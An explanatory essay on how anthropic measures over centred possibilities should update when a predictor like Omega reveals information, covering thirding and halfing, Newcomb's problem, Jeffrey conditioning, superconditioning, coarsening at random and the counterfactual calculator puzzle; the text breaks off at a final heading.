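# Updating an anthropic measure on what a predictor reveals: deleting possibilities or reweighting them

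## What is an anthropic measure, and what could a predictor tell you about your place in it?

An anthropic measure assigns weights to the situations a person might be in. Each situation specifies what the world is like and which person in that world (or which copy of a person, or which moment of a life) one is. Philosophers use such measures for people who may know a great deal about the world but not their own place in it. If a being who predicts people almost perfectly tells such a person something, what should happen to the weights? This question has no established debate under its own name. The relevant arguments come from work on self-locating belief, probability updating and decision theory, and one small case can introduce most of them.

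You go to sleep knowing the following plan. Omega, the usual name for the predictor in these puzzles, will toss a fair coin. On heads, Omega makes one copy of you and puts it in Room 1. On tails, Omega makes two copies and puts one in Room 1 and the other in Room 2. The original never wakes. The rooms look alike from the inside, and every copy remembers going to sleep. You wake up in one of them, and Omega, who does not lie, is about to speak. Three possibilities are open:

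- H1: the coin fell heads, and you are the only copy.
- T1: the coin fell tails, and you are the copy in Room 1.
- T2: the coin fell tails, and you are the copy in Room 2.

There are only two possible worlds, one for each side of the coin. Even with a complete description of the tails world, you wouldn't know which of its two inhabitants you are. A *centred possibility* (most philosophers write "centred world") specifies both a world and a position in it. The idea that beliefs are about centred possibilities rather than plain worlds goes back to Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). The standard example is John Perry's amnesiac, lost in a library, who reads a biography of himself and learns many facts about its subject without learning that he is that man.

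The case resembles two better-known problems. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman either once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory of each waking. In Nick Bostrom's Incubator, a machine in an otherwise empty world creates one person or two. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, treats these as variants of one problem that differ in how much the people care about one another, or how much one person cares about herself at other times.

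### Two ways to weight the three possibilities

The coin gives each world a prior weight of 1/2. The dispute is over the tails world, which has two people in it.

| | H1 | T1 | T2 | Total | Heads, after rescaling to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

Thirders give every copy the full weight of its world. They follow the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers who, for all you know, might exist. The three wakings feel the same, and if Omega ran the experiment a thousand times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and 1,000 would follow tails, so about a third of the wakings would be heads wakings.

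Halfers divide each world's weight among the copies in it. They rely on the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you keep the ordinary probability of each world and treat yourself as a random draw from the people in that world. They argue that you knew before going to sleep that you would wake up whichever way the coin fell, so waking gives you no new evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads should stay at 1/2.

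Both positions have awkward consequences. If Omega makes a million copies on tails, a thirder's credence in heads drops to one in 1,000,001, and by the same reasoning a thirder can become nearly certain that the universe is enormous before anyone has looked. A halfer's credence depends on who counts as "the people in that world", the *reference class*. Armstrong limits it to the people woken in the experiment, and the weights in the table hold only under that choice. Suppose instead that it also includes *n* onlookers who exist whichever way the coin lands. A halfer who knows that she is one of the copies then has a credence in heads of (n + 2)/(3n + 4) (own arithmetic). This is 1/2 with no onlookers and about 0.36 with eight, and it approaches the thirder's 1/3 as *n* grows. It seems odd that bystanders with no part in the experiment should affect what she thinks about the coin. In what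 follows, the reference class is the copies alone.

The thirder's weights add up to 3/2, which is the expected number of copies. Dividing by that total turns them into credences of 1/3 each, but it doesn't change which act is best. That depends only on the ratios between the weights, because doubling every weight doubles the expected value of every act. The total can still be worth keeping, since it shows how much of the original measure a message has removed. On hearing "tails", a thirder who deletes H1 goes from a total of 3/2 to 1, and a halfer who does the same goes from 1 to 1/2.

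### Belief or concern

The obvious way to read a situation's weight is as a degree of belief, meaning how confident you are that you are in that situation. You can also read it as how much you care about what happens there.

The second reading sounds less strange once one notices that a weight in a decision multiplies a value. Halving the weight on T2 therefore gives the same result in every calculation as keeping the weight and caring half as much about what happens in T2. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* starts from that multiplication and lists four things the weights on possible worlds might be: beliefs about which single world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, measures of how real each world is, or measures of how much one cares about each. Dai leans towards the last, arguing that any starting distribution looks arbitrary and that arbitrariness is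 easier to accept in values than in beliefs. One reader objected that a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste. The reply in the same discussion was that nobody chooses their concerns at will. Someone who came to believe that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds where they win. That seems right to me as psychology, but it does not show which concerns a person ought to have.

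<!-- Correction to the last sentence above: read "As psychology that seems right, but it does not show which concerns a person ought to have." -->

An academic version of the concern reading comes from the philosophy of quantum mechanics. On the Everett (or many-worlds) interpretation, every outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that an observer who knows this has nothing to be uncertain about, because she knows that she will split and what each successor will see. The observer still needs weights to decide how to act, and Greaves interprets them as the degrees to which she cares about her future branches. Dai leaves these weights to the agent's values, but Greaves holds that a rational agent's concern should follow the squared amplitudes of quantum theory, which she ends by accepting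 more or less as a primitive principle.

In the coin case, concern can reproduce both rows of the table. Someone who wants to maximize the copies' total welfare counts each copy at the full 1/2, while someone who wants to maximize their average welfare counts each tails copy at 1/4 (own arithmetic). Bets do not cleanly separate belief from concern either, as *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) shows with an example. Each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she chooses between a chocolate if the coin fell heads and a chocolate if a random number comes out below *p*. The *p* at which she is indifferent depends on how she values repeated experiences, even though her information stays the same. If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent at *p* = 1/3. If repeating an identical experience adds no value, she wants only to have it at least once.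 The bet on heads achieves that with probability 1/2, and the random number achieves it with probability p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2. Setting the two equal gives p ≈ 0.382.

Whether you read the measure as belief or as caring makes little difference until a message arrives. Learning that you are not in Room 2 gives you an excellent reason to stop believing that you are there, but a much weaker reason to stop caring about whoever is.

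### Newcomb's problem

The predictor comes from a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, state it with the standard sums. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor, Omega, has already predicted your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

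*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would give you the best news about the outcome. One-boxing is evidence that you will get $1,000,000, while two-boxing is evidence that you will get only $1,000, so an evidential reasoner one-boxes. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Your choice can't change what is in the box, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever it contains, so a causal reasoner two-boxes. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% of professional philosophers favored two-boxing and 31.2% favored one-boxing.

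The disagreement arises even when Omega is far from perfect. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if the predictor is right 75% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000, against $251,000 for two-boxing. Evidential reasoning favors one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05% (own arithmetic).

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what to do, or with what probability, for each thing you might observe. In the basic problem there is nothing special to observe, so a policy is just a probability of one-boxing. A policy is *ex ante* optimal if it has the best expected result as judged before any observation, and for Newcomb's problem that policy is to one-box. However, Cooper and colleagues point out that if Omega made the prediction by reading your DNA at birth, a causal reasoner choosing a policy at any later time would still choose two-boxing. They therefore judge policies evidentially,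 treating the prediction as varying with the policy.

### What Omega can reveal

Omega might tell you a **fact about the world**, such as "the coin fell tails". This rules out H1 but doesn't favor either of the tails copies, T1 and T2. Thirders and halfers disagreed about how likely heads was, but both gave T1 and T2 equal weight, so they agree once H1 is deleted.

Omega might instead tell you your **position**: "you are in Room 1." That excludes T2 and leaves H1 and T1, one possibility from each world, whose relative weight thirders and halfers dispute. How the remaining weights should then change is also disputed. Information about position can also settle the coin. "You are in Room 2" leaves only T2, so the coin fell tails. The same can happen in *Incubator*. In the version in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020), the machine makes a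 black-bearded man on tails, and on heads a black-bearded man and a white-bearded one. A man who finds that his beard is white knows the coin fell heads, while a man with a black beard still has two possibilities to weigh.

In Newcomb's problem, Omega could reveal **its own prediction**, or equivalently the contents of the opaque box, since the prediction determines whether the box is filled. This is a fact about the world, but it is also evidence about a choice you have not yet made. Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and that you begin at even odds on which you are. There are four possibilities, since the box may be full or empty and you may take one box or both. Learning that the box is full deletes the two possibilities with an empty box, and the remaining weights favour one-boxing by 99 to 1 (own arithmetic). It also matters whether Omega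 predicted what you would do after hearing the announcement or what you would have done without it, because the announcement may change your mind.

Finally, Omega might tell you **what happens in a counterfactual**. It might say, "The coin fell heads. Had it fallen tails, I would have given each copy $10,000, provided I foresaw that you would hand me $100 on hearing this." The first sentence excludes T1 and T2. The second excludes nothing further, since it describes only possibilities that are already excluded. The offer gives you a reason to pay only if T1 and T2 still have nonzero weight, because otherwise paying just loses you $100.

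### Three responses

One response to the simplest message, "the coin fell tails", is *deletion*, which sets H1 to zero and keeps T1 and T2 in their previous ratio. Deletion followed by rescaling the total to one is ordinary conditionalization, the textbook rule for updating probabilities.

Another is *reweighting*, meaning any change to the ratios among the possibilities that remain open. For example, if you suspect that Omega speaks to the copy in Room 1 more often than to the copy in Room 2, hearing anything from Omega would be a reason to raise T1 above T2, even though the words favour neither.

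Or you can leave the measure unchanged. H1 keeps its weight of 1/2 even though you now know the coin did not fall heads. You look for the policy that does best across all three possibilities by their original weights, and use the message only to find out which part of that policy applies.

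## When does reweighting differ from deleting possibilities in a larger space?

An update that changes the ratios among H1, T1 and T2 can still be a deletion in a larger space, where each possibility also records what Omega said. For a finite list of possibilities, there is an exact test of whether an update can be represented this way.

Let w(x) be the weight of possibility x, and let E be the set of possibilities that a message leaves open. Deletion replaces w with a new measure w′:

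w′(x) = w(x) if x is in E, and w′(x) = 0 otherwise.

If x and y are both in E and w(y) > 0, then w′(x)/w′(y) = w(x)/w(y), because neither weight has changed. Rescaling the total to one divides both weights by the same number, so it doesn't change the ratio either.

Reweighting multiplies each weight by a factor that may vary from one possibility to the next:

w′(x) = w(x)f(x), with f(x) ≥ 0.

Deletion is the special case in which f is 1 inside E and 0 outside it. A change counts as reweighting only if f differs among the possibilities that stay open.

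### Evidence that excludes nothing

Some evidence shifts your weights without ruling anything out. Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare that you know is read by either Olivier or Gielgud, and you give them about even odds. Once you hear the voice, you are 90% sure that it is Gielgud's, but you couldn't put exactly what you heard into a sentence, so you have no proposition to condition on.

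Jeffrey's rule for such cases, now known as *Jeffrey conditioning*, starts by dividing the possibilities into cells E₁, E₂ and so on. The experience gives each cell a new probability q(Eᵢ). Inside each cell, the old proportions stand:

q(A) = q(E₁)p(A | E₁) + q(E₂)p(A | E₂) + …

Jeffrey's rule is correct exactly when the experience leaves the probabilities conditional on each cell unchanged, a requirement he calls rigidity. Ordinary conditioning is the case where one cell gets probability 1.

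Suppose Omega announces the result of the coin toss through a thick wall, and you think you heard "heads". If you are a thirder, your credence in heads might rise from 1/3 to 4/5. The remaining 1/5 is split equally between T1 and T2, since what you heard is no evidence about which room you are in if the coin landed tails. The factor f is 12/5 for H1 and 3/10 for each of T1 and T2 (own arithmetic).

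If every possibility has its own cell, any change from an all-positive prior counts as Jeffrey conditioning. Jeffrey remarks that to use such cells is "simply to start over from scratch". The rule constrains the update only if some cell holds two or more possibilities. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) states this condition as a requirement that at least two possibilities share the same factor f.

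### Bayes' rule as deletion

Now suppose Omega says "hello" to some copies and nothing to the rest. The copy in H1 hears "hello" with probability 1/2, the one in T1 with probability 3/4, and the one in T2 with probability 1/4. These probabilities describe Omega's *protocol*, its rule for deciding whom to address and what to say, and we take them as known for now. You hear "hello".

Bayes' rule multiplies each possibility's old weight by the probability of the message given that possibility. For a thirder, the three weights of 1/2 become 1/4, 3/8 and 1/8. Dividing by their total of 3/4 gives credences of 1/3 in H1, 1/2 in T1 and 1/6 in T2. This is reweighting, because all three possibilities are still open and the ratios among them have changed. The message has a different probability under each possibility, so Jeffrey conditioning can produce this result only if all three new credences are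 supplied as inputs.

But now list pairs instead, each made up of a possibility and a message (own arithmetic):

| | "Hello" | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| T1 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| T2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

Hearing "hello" only deletes the silence column. The remaining weights are 1/4, 3/8 and 1/8, as before. Equivalently, 1,200 runs of the experiment, split evenly between heads and tails, produce 600 copies of each kind, of whom 300, 450 and 150 hear "hello". Deleting the 900 copies who hear nothing leaves 900, divided in the proportions 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

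Statisticians use the same procedure when a likelihood is too hard to calculate. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from each, and delete every draw whose simulated data don't match the real data. *Approximate Bayesian Computational methods* (2011) credits the idea to a 1984 paper by Rubin, who offered it as an intuitive way to understand posteriors. The probability of keeping each draw equals its likelihood, so you can read a Bayesian factor f(x) as the fraction of x's weight that remains after the deletion.

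The blog post *Your existence is informative* defines evidence as "what excludes possibilities." Seeing the sun shine is evidence against rain because it excludes the worlds with grey skies. Seeing a picture of the sun excludes only the worlds in which you don't see that picture, and those are about as likely to be rainy as the rest. The post also requires the possibilities to be centred. "I was greeted" and "someone was greeted" exclude different possibilities. If Omega greets each copy independently, deleting only the worlds in which nobody hears "hello" gives heads a probability of 8/21, or about 0.38 (own arithmetic). Deleting centred pairs leaves a thirder at 1/3 and a halfer at 1/2.

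Working in too small a space can also hide a change in the probabilities. Someone who tracks only the coin will notice that the greeting leaves heads at 1/3. If she then applies Jeffrey conditioning with "heads" and "tails" as her cells, she will change nothing and miss that T1 is now three times as likely as T2. Her rule would have been correct if the two tails copies had been equally likely to hear the greeting. *Updating Probabilities* compares a "naive" space of this kind with a "sophisticated" one that includes the observations, and suggests that Jeffrey conditioning in the naive space is appropriate in few nontrivial cases.

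### When one change could have come from deletion

Now take an old distribution P and a new one P′, with no message in sight. Could *some* deletion in *some* larger space have led from one to the other? Diaconis and Zabell answered this in 1982, and philosophers call their result *superconditioning*. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, states it for finite and countably infinite spaces: such a deletion exists if and only if there is a constant B ≥ 1 such that, for every possibility x,

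P′(x) ≤ B·P(x).

Suppose P′ comes from conditioning on some event E in a larger space, where E has probability Q(E). The part of x that lies inside E has probability Q(E)P′(x). This can't exceed P(x), so the bound holds with B = 1/Q(E).

Conversely, if the bound holds, we can split each x of positive probability into a part to keep and a part to discard, with the kept part making up a share P′(x)/(B·P(x)) of x's probability. The bound guarantees that no share exceeds 1. The kept parts have probabilities P′(x)/B, which add up to 1/B. Deleting the discarded parts and multiplying the remaining probabilities by B gives P′(x).

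In a finite space, you can always find a large enough B unless some possibility goes from zero to positive, so any reweighting of positive weights could in principle have come from a deletion in a larger space. With infinitely many possibilities, there may be no large enough B even if every possibility starts with positive weight. Suppose you assign probability 2/3ⁿ to there being *n* copies, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then move to 1/2ⁿ. The ratio of new to old probability grows without limit as n increases, so no deletion could have produced the change (own arithmetic).

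The theorem bears on an old disagreement about Jeffrey's rule. Lewis thought that an ideally rational person would always conditionalize, and that Jeffrey's advice was for fallible people who might mistake their evidence. Huttegger points out that this contrast is less sharp if a Jeffrey conditionalizer has an ideal counterpart who makes the same changes by conditionalizing. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable event exists mathematically, not that the person learned it.

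### The averaging test

A stricter test looks at every message you might have received, together with the posterior you would adopt after each. Write λ(m) for the probability of message m and Pₘ for the posterior that follows it. Huttegger proves that the whole set of changes can come from conditioning on a partition in one larger space if and only if there are probabilities λ(m), adding up to one, such that for every x

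P(x) = Σₘ λ(m)Pₘ(x).

The posteriors must average to the prior when each is weighted by the probability of its message. Economists call this result the *splitting lemma*, and *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) attributes it to Blackwell (1951), Aumann and Maschler (1995), and Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011).

The proof is short when there are finitely many possibilities and messages. Let π(m | x) be the probability of message m if x is the case. By Bayes' rule, λ(m)Pₘ(x) = P(x)π(m | x). Exactly one message arrives (silence counts as a message), so the probabilities π(m | x) sum to one over all messages. Summing both sides of the equation over m therefore gives Σₘ λ(m)Pₘ(x) = P(x).

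For the other direction, which *Signaling With Commitment* (2023) proves by constructing the message rule, start from posteriors that pass the test and define

π(m | x) = λ(m)Pₘ(x)/P(x).

These numbers are non-negative, and they sum to one for each x by the test, so they are valid message probabilities. With them, Bayes' rule returns the posteriors you started with. If P(x) = 0, you can choose any message probabilities for x, since they don't affect the result.

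The greeting passes this test. A thirder's credences in H1, T1 and T2 are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 after "hello", and 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 after silence. Each message has probability 1/2, so the credence in each possibility averages to 1/3. You can also recover the protocol from the posteriors. For example, the probability that the copy in T1 hears "hello" is (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/3) = 3/4. If you don't rescale, you don't need to average, because the weights in each row of the table only have to add up to the original weight (own arithmetic).

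A change can pass the test and still be unreasonable. Huttegger describes an agent with two possible posteriors, each of which gives probability 9/10 to the agent having the *other* one. A prior halfway between them passes the test, even though the agent will be badly wrong about her own beliefs whichever posterior she ends up with. Huttegger therefore treats the test as at most a necessary condition for rational learning.

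### Changes that are not deletion in disguise

**Posteriors that fail the averaging test.** Suppose a thirder's credence in heads would rise from 1/3 to 3/5 on hearing "hello" and to 2/5 on hearing nothing. Deletion could produce either change alone but not both, because 1/3 would have to be a weighted average of 3/5 and 2/5, and every such average is above 1/3. Before Omega speaks, each copy would take 34 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Afterwards, each would buy it back for 39 cents whether or not it heard "hello", at a certain loss of 5 cents (own arithmetic). *Imaging*, a rule that moves the weight of an excluded possibility to the nearest surviving one, can also fail the test.

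Thirding faces the halfer's objection here in another form. If waking is the only possible message, a thirder's posteriors for heads average to 1/3 instead of the prior 1/2. Conditioning on an event can lower the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3 only if that event had a probability of at most 3/4, so waking can't have been certain.

A thirder can supply such an event by enlarging the space to include two candidates for existence, where you are equally likely to be either. Tails creates both, but heads creates only one. This gives four possibilities with probability 1/4 each, and in one of them the coin falls heads and you don't exist. Waking deletes that possibility and leaves three equally likely ones. The update now passes the test, since 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2 (own arithmetic).

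The drawback of the larger space is that it includes a "message" nobody could receive, namely that you were not created. *Your existence is informative* accepts something close to this. On its account, either someone else might have existed when you did not, or you must define "yourself" as someone who always exists, in which case you no longer know whether you are that person. One reader replied that existence differs from ordinary evidence. Ordinarily, you can check whether X is true and find that it is false, but if your existence depends on X, the alternative to observing X is observing nothing. The averaging test can't settle this dispute, because it applies only once you have decided which possibilities belong in the prior.

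Suppose Omega reveals that tails also led to a copy in a Room 3 that you had never considered. That possibility had zero weight, so neither multiplying its weight nor deleting other possibilities can make it positive, however finely you divide the space. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, observes that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

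The same difficulty arises with possibilities you have already deleted. Suppose you set the measures of T1 and T2 to zero on hearing that the coin fell heads. If Omega then tells you what it would have done on tails, you can't restore T1 and T2 by reweighting, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. You would have to go back to the earlier measure.

**Weights that depend on your own choice.** Suppose Omega creates the second tails copy only if it foresees that you will press a button. If you press, a thirder's weights for H1, T1 and T2 are each 1/2, so the credence in heads is 1/3. If you don't, the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the credence in heads is 1/2. Each act has its own measure, and no message leads from one to the other.

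You can treat this update as a deletion by adding your act to each possibility, but then you need a prior probability *r* that you will press. Your credence in heads while you deliberate is 1/(2 + r), which depends on a forecast of what you are trying to decide (own arithmetic). Once you have decided, you delete the possibilities containing the act you rejected, so the deletion comes from your decision and not from anything Omega said. A predictor that makes its forecasts by simulating you can create the same dependence if the number of simulations it runs depends on what the first one chooses.

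## Does it matter why the predictor says what it says?

Suppose Omega tells you that the coin fell tails. Deleting H1 leaves T1 and T2 with equal weight. But if you also knew that Omega announces the result only to people in Room 2, you would know that you are in Room 2. You could exclude T1 because a copy in Room 1 would have heard nothing, even though what Omega said is consistent with T1.

The Monty Hall puzzle is the best-known example of what goes wrong when people ignore why they were told something. A car is behind one of three doors, with goats behind the other two, and you pick door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens one of the other doors to show a goat. This time he opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3. If he chooses by a fair coin when he has a choice, the remaining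 weights are 1/6 for door 1 and 1/3 for door 2, so switching wins two times out of three. Just deleting door 3 would wrongly make doors 1 and 2 equally likely and give you no reason to switch.

### When deleting is enough

*Updating Probabilities*, by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, examines the exact condition under which you can delete what the words exclude and stop there. Statisticians call it *coarsening at random*. For every two possibilities x and y that the message leaves open, and that had positive weight to begin with, it requires

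Pr(message | x) = Pr(message | y).

Bayes' rule then multiplies the weight of every open possibility by the same number, so the ratios between them stay the same. "Coarsening" means that the speaker replaces the exact truth with a set of possibilities that contains it.

The host in Monty Hall can't satisfy this condition, however he chooses between doors 2 and 3. If the car is behind door 2, he always opens door 3. So when door 3 is open, deletion gives the right answer only if the host would also always open it with the car behind door 1. But then he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who sees door 2 open should be certain of door 3, but deletion gives even odds to doors 1 and 3. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition fails whenever there are two possible messages and they overlap, unless you were already certain whether the truth lay in the overlap.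 They also show that the condition holds under every protocol only when no two possible messages overlap.

Some protocols satisfy the condition even though their messages overlap. Suppose the host could also open the door you picked, and chose at random between the two doors with goats. He would then have a 1/2 chance of opening door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so even odds would be correct.

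The condition also holds if Omega chooses a question without looking at the answer. For example, Omega could toss a second coin to decide between "Did the first coin fall heads?" and "Is this person in Room 1?", and then tell you the true answer. "The coin fell tails" leaves T1 and T2 open, while "you are in Room 1" leaves H1 and T1 open, so the messages overlap at T1. You can still safely delete the possibilities that the answer rules out, because each one it leaves open had a 1/2 chance of producing it (own arithmetic). If Omega volunteers a remark instead, the possibilities it leaves open may not have been equally likely to produce it.

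A record of Omega's past remarks wouldn't tell you whether the condition holds. *Updating Probabilities* cites a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any set of message frequencies is compatible with coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern point out that making the two compatible may require giving zero probability to possibilities you considered open. For example, if the host opens doors 2 and 3 equally often, the condition can hold only if the car is always behind door 1 or never behind it.

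### "I am speaking to you"

In the example with the copies, if Omega says only "I am speaking to you," this is true of anyone who hears it, so it excludes none of H1, T1 and T2. A thirder starts with a weight of 1/2 on each. The table gives the weights that remain under three protocols, and the credence in heads for thirders and halfers (own arithmetic).

| Omega's protocol | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, thirding | Heads, halfing |
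|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak to every copy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Speak to one randomly chosen copy in each world | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Pick a room at random and speak to anyone in it | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If Omega speaks to every copy, you were sure to hear the sentence, so you learn nothing from hearing it. If Omega speaks to one copy in each world, a tails copy had a 1/2 chance of hearing it, while the heads copy was certain to. In 1,000 runs Omega would speak to about 500 heads copies and 500 tails copies, so a thirder who hears the sentence raises their credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2.

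On tails, the protocol that picks a room does the same thing as choosing a copy at random. On heads, Omega picks the empty Room 2 half the time and speaks to nobody. That lowers the number of heads copies who hear the sentence to about 250 in 1,000 runs, and the thirder stays at 1/3. So "Omega chose one copy at random" doesn't fully describe the protocol, because it leaves out what Omega would have done in a world with fewer copies.

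### Is there a protocol behind your existence?

Under the protocol where the predictor speaks to one copy in each world, the thirder ends up with the weights a halfer starts with: 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This suggests that the two camps might be disagreeing about a selection procedure, and several philosophers have analyzed self-locating belief in roughly this way.

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* describes an experiment with a large pool of potential subjects, in which a hundred times as many are used if a coin lands tails as if it lands heads. If the experimenter picks subjects from the pool at random, finding yourself in the experiment should make you about 99% confident in tails. If you were guaranteed to take part, being in the experiment gives you no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The paper holds that existing is more like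 being picked at random, and on that basis rejects the Doomsday argument that your early place in human history makes a short future more likely.

Bradley takes the opposite view in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, arguing that the difficulty in these cases comes from selection effects, not self-location. Bradley defends both the Doomsday argument and the halfer's answer to Sleeping Beauty. Bradley models Sleeping Beauty with an urn that contains one small ball and one large ball if the coin lands heads, and two small balls if it lands tails. Small balls stand for days on which she is awake. The drawing procedure always produces a small ball if the urn contains one, so a small ball is certain either way and is no evidence about the coin. If the draw were random, a small ball would have probability 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, and drawing one would lower the credence in heads to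 1/3 (own arithmetic).

Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, agrees that one should model how the evidence came about, but denies that this settles the dispute. Part of the criticism is aimed at two protocols from Halpern. In one, "Nature" decides the coin first and then which day it is, which gives heads 1/2. In the other, Nature decides the day first, which gives heads 1/3. Hansen points out that these don't correspond to two different ways of running the Sleeping Beauty experiment. There are also at least four candidate protocols, because one must decide whether the combination of heads and Tuesday gets some probability before Beauty's evidence rules it out. One of the four gives heads a credence of only 1/4. Hansen thinks all four are wrong to guarantee Beauty's existence, which should count as evidence too.

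The objection that there is no fact about which protocol Nature used seems right for Sleeping Beauty, but it is much weaker for Omega's announcements, because Omega either would or would not have spoken to you if you had been the only copy, and you could ask Omega which is true.

### The calculator

So far the protocol has affected what you should believe about your own situation. In Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Calculation* (2011), Omega asks you about a situation you know you are not in.

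You are taking a test that asks whether Q is even, where Q is given by a formula too complicated to work out by hand. You have no prior reason to favor either answer. Your old calculator is right 99% of the time, and its errors are random. You type in the formula, the display shows "even", and you write "even" on your sheet. Omega then appears and asks you to consider the counterfactual in which you typed in the same formula and the display showed "odd". You choose what Omega will write on the test sheet in that counterfactual, regardless of what your counterpart would have written. Given that you are 99% sure that Q is even, should you tell Omega to write "even"?

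Before you use the calculator, the weights are as follows.

| | Display shows "even" | Display shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Q is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Choosing the best policy by these original weights gives the *updateless* answer, "odd". Your instruction affects only the right-hand column, and Q is odd in 99% of that column's weight. Writing "even" on your own sheet and "odd" on the other gives a correct answer with probability 0.99, compared with 0.5 for writing "even" on both.

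Many readers thought the answer was obviously "even". Q is a fixed number, and its parity can't depend on what a calculator displays. If Q is probably even, the calculator in the counterfactual probably made a mistake, and you can correct it. Deletion supports this reasoning because it removes the right-hand column and leaves you with only your 99% confidence in "even".

The problem with this argument is that the number of worlds you affect also depends on Q. If Q is even, the display shows "odd" in only 1% of worlds, but if Q is odd, it does so in 99% of them. One participant in the discussion described writing "even" as accepting a 1% chance of ruining 99% of worlds in return for a 99% chance of improving 1% of them. Multiplying each chance by its share of worlds gives the same result, so on this description the decision is a tie, whereas the updateless calculation makes "odd" better by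 a wide margin.

They assume different protocols. The updateless calculation takes as given that Omega visits someone whose display shows "even" and asks about the worlds that show "odd". The tie comes from assuming that Omega visits a world at random and asks about the worlds with the opposite display. (This makes most sense if all the worlds exist, as branches do on the Everett interpretation.) The next table shows the expected share of correct sheets under each protocol, and under a third in which Omega visits only worlds where the calculator is right. The first two rows follow calculations from the discussion, and the last is my own arithmetic.

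| Whom Omega visits | Write what your own display shows | Write what the other display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone whose display shows "even" | 50% | 99% |
| Someone in a randomly chosen world | 99% | 99% |
| Someone whose calculator is right | 100% | 99% |

In the random case, if you repeat your own display, there is a 99% chance that all the sheets are right and a 1% chance that all are wrong. If you leave the other display's answer in place, exactly 99% of the sheets are certain to be right. The participant who described this trade-off chose "odd" because they were averse to risk.

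Another participant said that you should ask Omega what rules it follows before you answer. In the participant's example, you believe that 2 + 2 = 4, and Omega tells you that a counterpart believes just as firmly that 2 + 2 = 3. If Omega visits everyone and always picks a counterpart who disagrees, the report shouldn't change your mind. If Omega picks the counterpart at random, the disagreement should make you less confident, because you are about as likely as the counterpart to be the deceived one. The same reasoning applies to the calculator. If Omega always picks a counterpart who disagrees, you should stay 99% sure that Q is even. If it picks at random, the probability that you read "even" and hear about an "odd" is 0.99 × 0.01 if Q is even and 0.01 × 0.99 if Q is odd, so you should drop to 50% (own arithmetic).

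The reply was that the puzzle doesn't require you to revise your belief about Q when you meet Omega. You already knew that the display could have shown "odd", and you only have to decide what should happen in that case. Any trick in how Omega chooses whom to visit would have been part of the problem statement. This is a fair defense of the puzzle, but it implies that Omega's way of choosing could matter.

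Treating "even" as a fixed part of the problem while keeping the original weights amounts to assuming the protocol in the table's first row. A critic in the discussion called this a misapplication of updateless reasoning, which should consider a response to every possible observation. In the critic's example, an urn has either 90% or 10% red balls, with even odds. A player draws a red ball, puts it back, and can draw again, winning 1 if the color matches and losing 2 if it doesn't. Fixing "red" in the problem statement while keeping the original odds gives the second draw a value of −0.5. The correct value is 0.46, which comes from evaluating the policy of drawing again whatever color came first. The other side replied that every thought experiment needs a boundary, because otherwise no one could analyze it without considering all the others. That is true, but the choice of boundary can change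 the answer.

Participants also disagreed about how the counterfactual comes about. If Omega overwrites the display, the "odd" it shows is no evidence about Q, and your own reading is the better guide. The updateless answer requires that the calculator produced the counterfactual display by working normally. If it did, the answer holds even when your own evidence is far stronger. In a variant from the same discussion, you establish your answer by a method that fails once in a trillion, while the counterfactual has only a calculator that fails one time in ten. The updateless advice is still to write what that calculator shows. This advice depends on giving weight to worlds that your observation has excluded, as in the counterfactual mugging, a better-known puzzle in which Omega asks you to pay because of how a coin might have landed.

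### When you don't know the protocol

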